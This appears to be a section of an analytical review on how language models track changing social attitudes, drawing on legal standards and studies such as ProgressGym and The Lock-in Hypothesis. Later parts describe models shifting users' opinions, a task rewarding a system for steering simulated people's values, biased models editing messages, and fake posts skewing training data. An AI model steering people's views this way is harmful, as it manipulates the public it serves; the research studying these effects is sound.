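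Even training on good examples can have side effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports three sets of experiments in which models learned behaviour that was right in one context and applied it in another where it was wrong. Social norms depend heavily on context. Members of a group may use a reclaimed word among themselves, and a model that learned this from recent conversations might start using the word with everyone.

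Updating also makes earlier results harder to reproduce once the developer withdraws the old version. If a court needs the attitudes of an earlier year, the updated model may represent them less well than the old one did because of forgetting. Adapters partly solve these problems. Ahnert and colleagues kept one frozen model with a separate adapter for each week, so anyone who has the files can return to a particular week. With a commercial model, only the developer can preserve the old versions.

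Recent data on attitudes may be the hardest thing to obtain. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much survey data, or about 80,000 questions, to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07. An archive that Kim and Lee used holds more than 640,000 questions from American surveys, but they go back to 1935, and a developer training for current norms can use only the newest. In Kim and Lee's data, 60% of the General Social Survey questions appeared in only one year and another 17% in two, so for most of them a developer has no record of how opinion has changed.

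## Whether current attitudes are the right standard

All three safeguards treat a social judgment as faulty once it no longer matches what people think today. The reasoning behind them has five premises:

1. What people think settles the question, or at least helps to settle it.
2. The date that matters is today.
3. The public has a view that a model can match.
4. When that view changes, the model should follow.
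5. The public formed its view independently of the model.

Each premise holds for some questions and fails for others.

### Three kinds of legal standard

In law, the weight of public opinion depends on the standard a court applies. Arbel distinguishes three kinds. Under a descriptive standard, the answer is whatever people think or understand. A normative standard sets what people ought to do, whether or not they agree. A hybrid standard combines the two.

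| Standard | Example | Does an outdated majority view cause an error? | Does the current majority view decide the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether an advertisement would mislead consumers | Yes | Usually, if the majority is the right group to ask |
| Normative | Whether a police search was constitutionally reasonable | Only about background facts | No |
| Hybrid | Whether a shop was negligent | Yes, about what people do and expect | No, but it counts |

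The safeguards fit descriptive standards best. If most shoppers once thought that "natural" juice could contain added flavours and most now think it can't, a model that reflects the old view is wrong.

Even where current attitudes are the right standard, the majority may be the wrong group to consult. The Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement aimed at children by its effect on children. In some debt collection cases, American courts consider what the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand, and in others they consider what a reasonable consumer would understand. If 70% of people understand a collection letter but the least experienced 30% do not, an accurate report of the majority view gives the wrong answer under the first test. Models also make errors on descriptive questions for reasons unrelated to the age of their training data. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared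 models with people on the ordinary meaning of legal texts and found at best a moderate correlation between their judgments.

The best-known normative standard is the Hand formula, under which a person must take a precaution if its cost $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of an accident times the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

If a $500 handrail would prevent a 1-in-100 chance of a $100,000 injury, the expected loss is $1,000, and the owner should install it even if most people polled say they wouldn't bother. American courts likewise decide whether a search was reasonable by weighing the interests on each side, not by counting opinions. A newer model whose output only reflects what people think is therefore no closer to the answer than an older one.

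Public opinion still matters under normative standards, but less. Arbel imagines a court ruling that no reasonable person would have found a search coercive, although simulated respondents do find it coercive. He argues that the court may keep its ruling but should present it as a normative choice, not as a fact about people. An outdated estimate of public opinion could hide this disagreement between the court and the public.

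Negligence law considers common practice but also applies an independent standard of prudence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio warnings would have helped them avoid. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible. He wrote that common practice is usually a guide to prudence but is "never its measure".

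Ordinary people seem to combine the two elements similarly. Patel and colleagues built on a survey by Kevin Tobia, who found that people place the reasonable amount of something between the average and the ideal. Suppose shops take 20 minutes on average to mop up a spill, and people think 5 would be ideal and 10 is reasonable. If the average falls to 12, the reasonable time will probably fall too, even if nobody's ideal has changed. A model can therefore give an outdated answer about what is reasonable even if only its information about habits is out of date.

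### Judging past conduct and old documents

Arbel implies that a model trained before the pandemic is too old for today's negligence cases. But such a model might be the better choice for judging conduct from before the pandemic.

Suppose a waiter went to work with a cough in 2019, infected a customer, and the case reaches trial in 2026. Courts judge negligence by what was reasonable at the time, because people cannot follow a norm that does not exist yet. In 2019, many people saw working through a cough as dedication. A model retrained on later attitudes might judge the waiter too harshly, and so might respondents to a new survey, since they have lived through the pandemic. But if the court must also decide whether the restaurant's present sick-leave policy is adequate, it needs to consider attitudes in 2026.

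Whether current attitudes are the right standard for interpreting an old contract depends on what the parties agreed. A 1995 contract that requires "reasonable security" for customer records probably requires security that is reasonable now, because the parties chose a flexible standard instead of naming a particular lock. If the same contract limits a building to "family entertainment", a court may need to know what the parties meant by that in 1995.

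The words of an old statute can support a reading that conflicts with public attitudes at the time it was passed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the words in 1964, although few people then would have expected this result. The dissenting judges argued that what people expected in 1964 was itself evidence of what the words meant. A model that perfectly reproduced the attitudes of 1964 would not settle whether those attitudes should guide the reading of the statute.

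Arbel compares outdated models with originalism, but originalists choose the earlier date for a reason. They argue that only the people should change a constitution, through the proper procedure, and that a fixed meaning restrains judges. Their opponents can point to the Supreme Court's statement in 1958 that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment depends on "evolving standards of decency". Neither argument supports relying on a stale model whose attitudes date from around 2012, because originalists need evidence from the 1780s and their opponents need evidence from today. Nobody chose the period that the model's attitudes come from, and it may differ from one question to the next.

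Getting a model to judge by the standards of an earlier date is also hard. Naming the year in the prompt only partly shifts its answers toward those standards, and models understand old legal material less well. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which earlier decision a court had overruled, in cases dating back to 1810, and found lower accuracy on older cases.

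Training a model only on text from the period avoids later influence altogether. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) did this in *TimeCapsule* with texts from 1800 to 1875. Their model has no concept of a computer and described one as a "hypertrophied lung". Two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of the genuine excerpts for machine-written ones, so even experts may be unable to tell whether such a model represents its period well. A court could in principle use a similar model trained only on text up to 2019, but that text would still include decades of older attitudes.

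### Divided publics and changeable answers

Current norms can differ between groups, although the phrase suggests a single view to match. In the United States, Democrats overwhelmingly support same-sex marriage and most Republicans do not, so an accurate national figure describes neither group. Views can also differ with experience. Patel and colleagues cite research suggesting that men and women may disagree about whether a mistake about sexual consent was reasonable, and that Black and white people may disagree about whether a police stop was reasonable.

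The same person does not always answer a moral question the same way either. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the considerations were evenly balanced.

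In a large survey, changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. They matter more in post-training if a developer asks each rater only once. When the researchers trained a separate model to predict each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent.

Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

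Temporary changes in public opinion can also make current attitudes an unreliable standard. A developer who retrained a model soon after the September 2001 attacks would have taught it a reaction against immigration that had mostly faded by June 2002.

### When opinion turns against a minority

Americans have become less accepting of people changing their gender since 2021. The original argument about value lock-in relies on older text being less inclusive, but on this question an older model's judgments would be more accepting. All three safeguards would follow the decline. A reader who saw a 2021 cutoff tag would lower the model's estimate of acceptance, a domain restriction would last until the model's estimate matched current attitudes, and retraining would lower the estimate itself.

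Current attitudes are the right standard when a model reports public opinion. An organisation that defends transgender people, for example, needs to know how much support they have. But current attitudes may not be the right standard for the model's own verdicts, and retraining may change both. A developer who trains a model on recent text to correct its estimate of public opinion might also make it more tolerant of insults, without having decided to do so.

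Arbel acknowledges that simulated respondents favour majority views, and that courts must often resist these views to uphold equality and protect minorities. He recommends prompting models with minority personas, auditing differences between groups, and consulting real communities, because simulated answers become less accurate as a persona combines more characteristics. These checks can show that a minority disagrees, but someone still has to decide how much its view should count.

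Keeping older attitudes is not a general solution. Support for same-sex marriage rose for 25 years before it fell, so a model that kept the attitudes of 1996 would have been less accepting than the public throughout that period.

### Follow the public, keep to principles or present several views

People who disagree about what standard a model should follow can usually agree that its reports should be accurate, and they differ mainly over the judgments it should make.

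The case for following public opinion is that developers and judges are not representative of the public. A company that ignores public opinion has to put some other view in its place, so it is still not neutral. But a majority in a survey has less authority than a law, because legislators debate, voters can remove them, and constitutional rights limit what they can do to a minority.

When opinion turns against a group of people, stable principles protect them better than current attitudes do. But stable principles also preserve mistakes, because the developers who write them have the blind spots of their own time. A model with fixed principles also still needs current information to apply them. For example, the principle that one shouldn't insult people may stay the same for a century while which words are insulting changes every decade.

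A third option is to present several views, for example by giving the level of support in each party and each side's reasons. This works well when someone wants information, but not for a content filter, which must either remove a post or leave it up.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose choosing principles through a fair process instead of looking for one correct set of values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. The objection is correct, but moving the problem can still help, because people who disagree about a verdict or a policy often accept a jury or an election as the way to decide it.

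### Modelling the direction of moral change

A more ambitious idea is to train models on how values have changed, so that they do not simply repeat present values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, argue that every period has moral blind spots and that a model that follows current opinion will reinforce them. Slavery was once widely accepted, and people today may be making mistakes they cannot see.

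The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train two versions of Llama 3 for each century, 18 models in all. These models stand in for the people of their time. Answers to 5,104 questions place each one on 19 dimensions of value. An AI system then moves through the centuries and learns from each period's model in turn. There are three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
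- Predict: come close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: influence the simulated people, who also learn from the system, so that their values come closer to those of later centuries.

One approach trains the system on each century's preferences as they are. Another extrapolates the past trend two centuries ahead and trains the system on the result. The table gives each approach's best score under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate model to score replies, and under direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not. Higher scores are better.

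| Task | Training method | Current values | Extrapolated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Follow | DPO | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Neither approach is consistently better. With RLHF, extrapolation did better even at matching current values, where predicting future values should give no advantage. Qiu and colleagues think extrapolation made training more stable, which could also explain why it did better at prediction. They call the results exploratory.

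The historical models may also represent past attitudes poorly. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text before it was trained on text from the 13th century, and the researchers report that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the text is in English.

The deeper problem is that the scoring assumes later values are better. In the second and third tasks, a system scores higher the closer it brings values to those of later centuries, with the latest counting most. Qiu and colleagues describe this as neutral because it assumes no particular direction of change, but by this standard a model in 1996 would have made moral progress by adopting Bangladesh's later, more favourable view of army rule. Extrapolation also fails when a trend reverses, as American support for same-sex marriage did after 2022. History can help predict how attitudes will change,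 but deciding whether a change is good requires a moral argument.

### Models that influence the opinions they learn from

Current attitudes are a weaker standard if models helped to produce them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. If a developer retrains a model on what people influenced in this way write, the model learns partly from its own influence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this "performative target shift".

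In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined this loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. In the mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

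Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives the AI's report. The group settles permanently on a false answer when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and otherwise finds the true one. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in both directions are exactly at the threshold. Moral attitudes may have no true value for the group to miss. The nearest equivalent is a public that becomes ever more certain of a view that few of its members would have reached on their own.

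In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", also played by the model, whose only source was those people's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions that began varied had converged on a single view near one extreme after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the set-up made agreement likely because the simulated people received no new evidence and language models tend to give similar answers anyway.

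The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree of related topics. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

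On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes. Overall, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis that followed the most active users individually, all six measures declined, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

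The measure also captures topics better than opinions. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts, so a fall in diversity does not show that users have come to agree.

Tomašev and colleagues built a different model, in which social norms drift steadily and each person has an AI assistant that learns that person's values. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, the person lags behind the norms by

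$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

time steps. Here $w$ is how quickly the person learns from society, $\alpha$ how strongly the assistant influences the person, and $\lambda$ how quickly the assistant updates. With the researchers' default values ($w = 0.05$, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone the assistant does not influence. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24.

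This supports frequent updating, but the model assumes that closeness to current norms is a benefit, which is the point in dispute. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

Updating a language model on users' opinions helps when those opinions reflect new experience and does harm when they mostly repeat what the model told users earlier. The two mathematical models can therefore both be right, even though they seem to have opposite implications. In one, faster learning from users reduces the lag, while in the other, giving users' beliefs more weight pushes the group towards the threshold for lock-in.

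### Machine-written and fabricated text

A model can also affect its successors without changing anyone's mind, because people publish what it writes. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft or refine text. In its five studies, 2,939 writers wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. The help distorted perceptions of the writers and their opinions. A developer who collects recent posts to learn what people think may therefore also collect distortions that earlier models introduced.

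*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes how such distortions could spread. If the same biased model edits messages between many people, each person responds to slightly altered versions of the others' views, and the bias can grow as the group forms an opinion.

Some people also fabricate public opinion deliberately. Arbel cites reports that US agencies received millions of comments on some prominent proposals, many of them fake or manipulated. Recent text is easier to distort than an archive built up over decades because there is less of it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 recent posts about a proposed law, split evenly for and against. If a campaign adds 2,000 fake posts against the law, apparent support falls from 50% to 42%. Adding the same 2,000 to a million older posts, also evenly split, would lower support by only about 0.1 percentage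 points.

Surveys that verify who is answering protect better against fake responses, but they cannot remove the influence that models have already had on real people. A pollster could ask respondents how much they use AI and compare changes in opinion between heavy and light users. A difference would not prove that AI caused it, since the two groups also differ in age and education, but it would give a developer reason to investigate before training the next model on those opinions.
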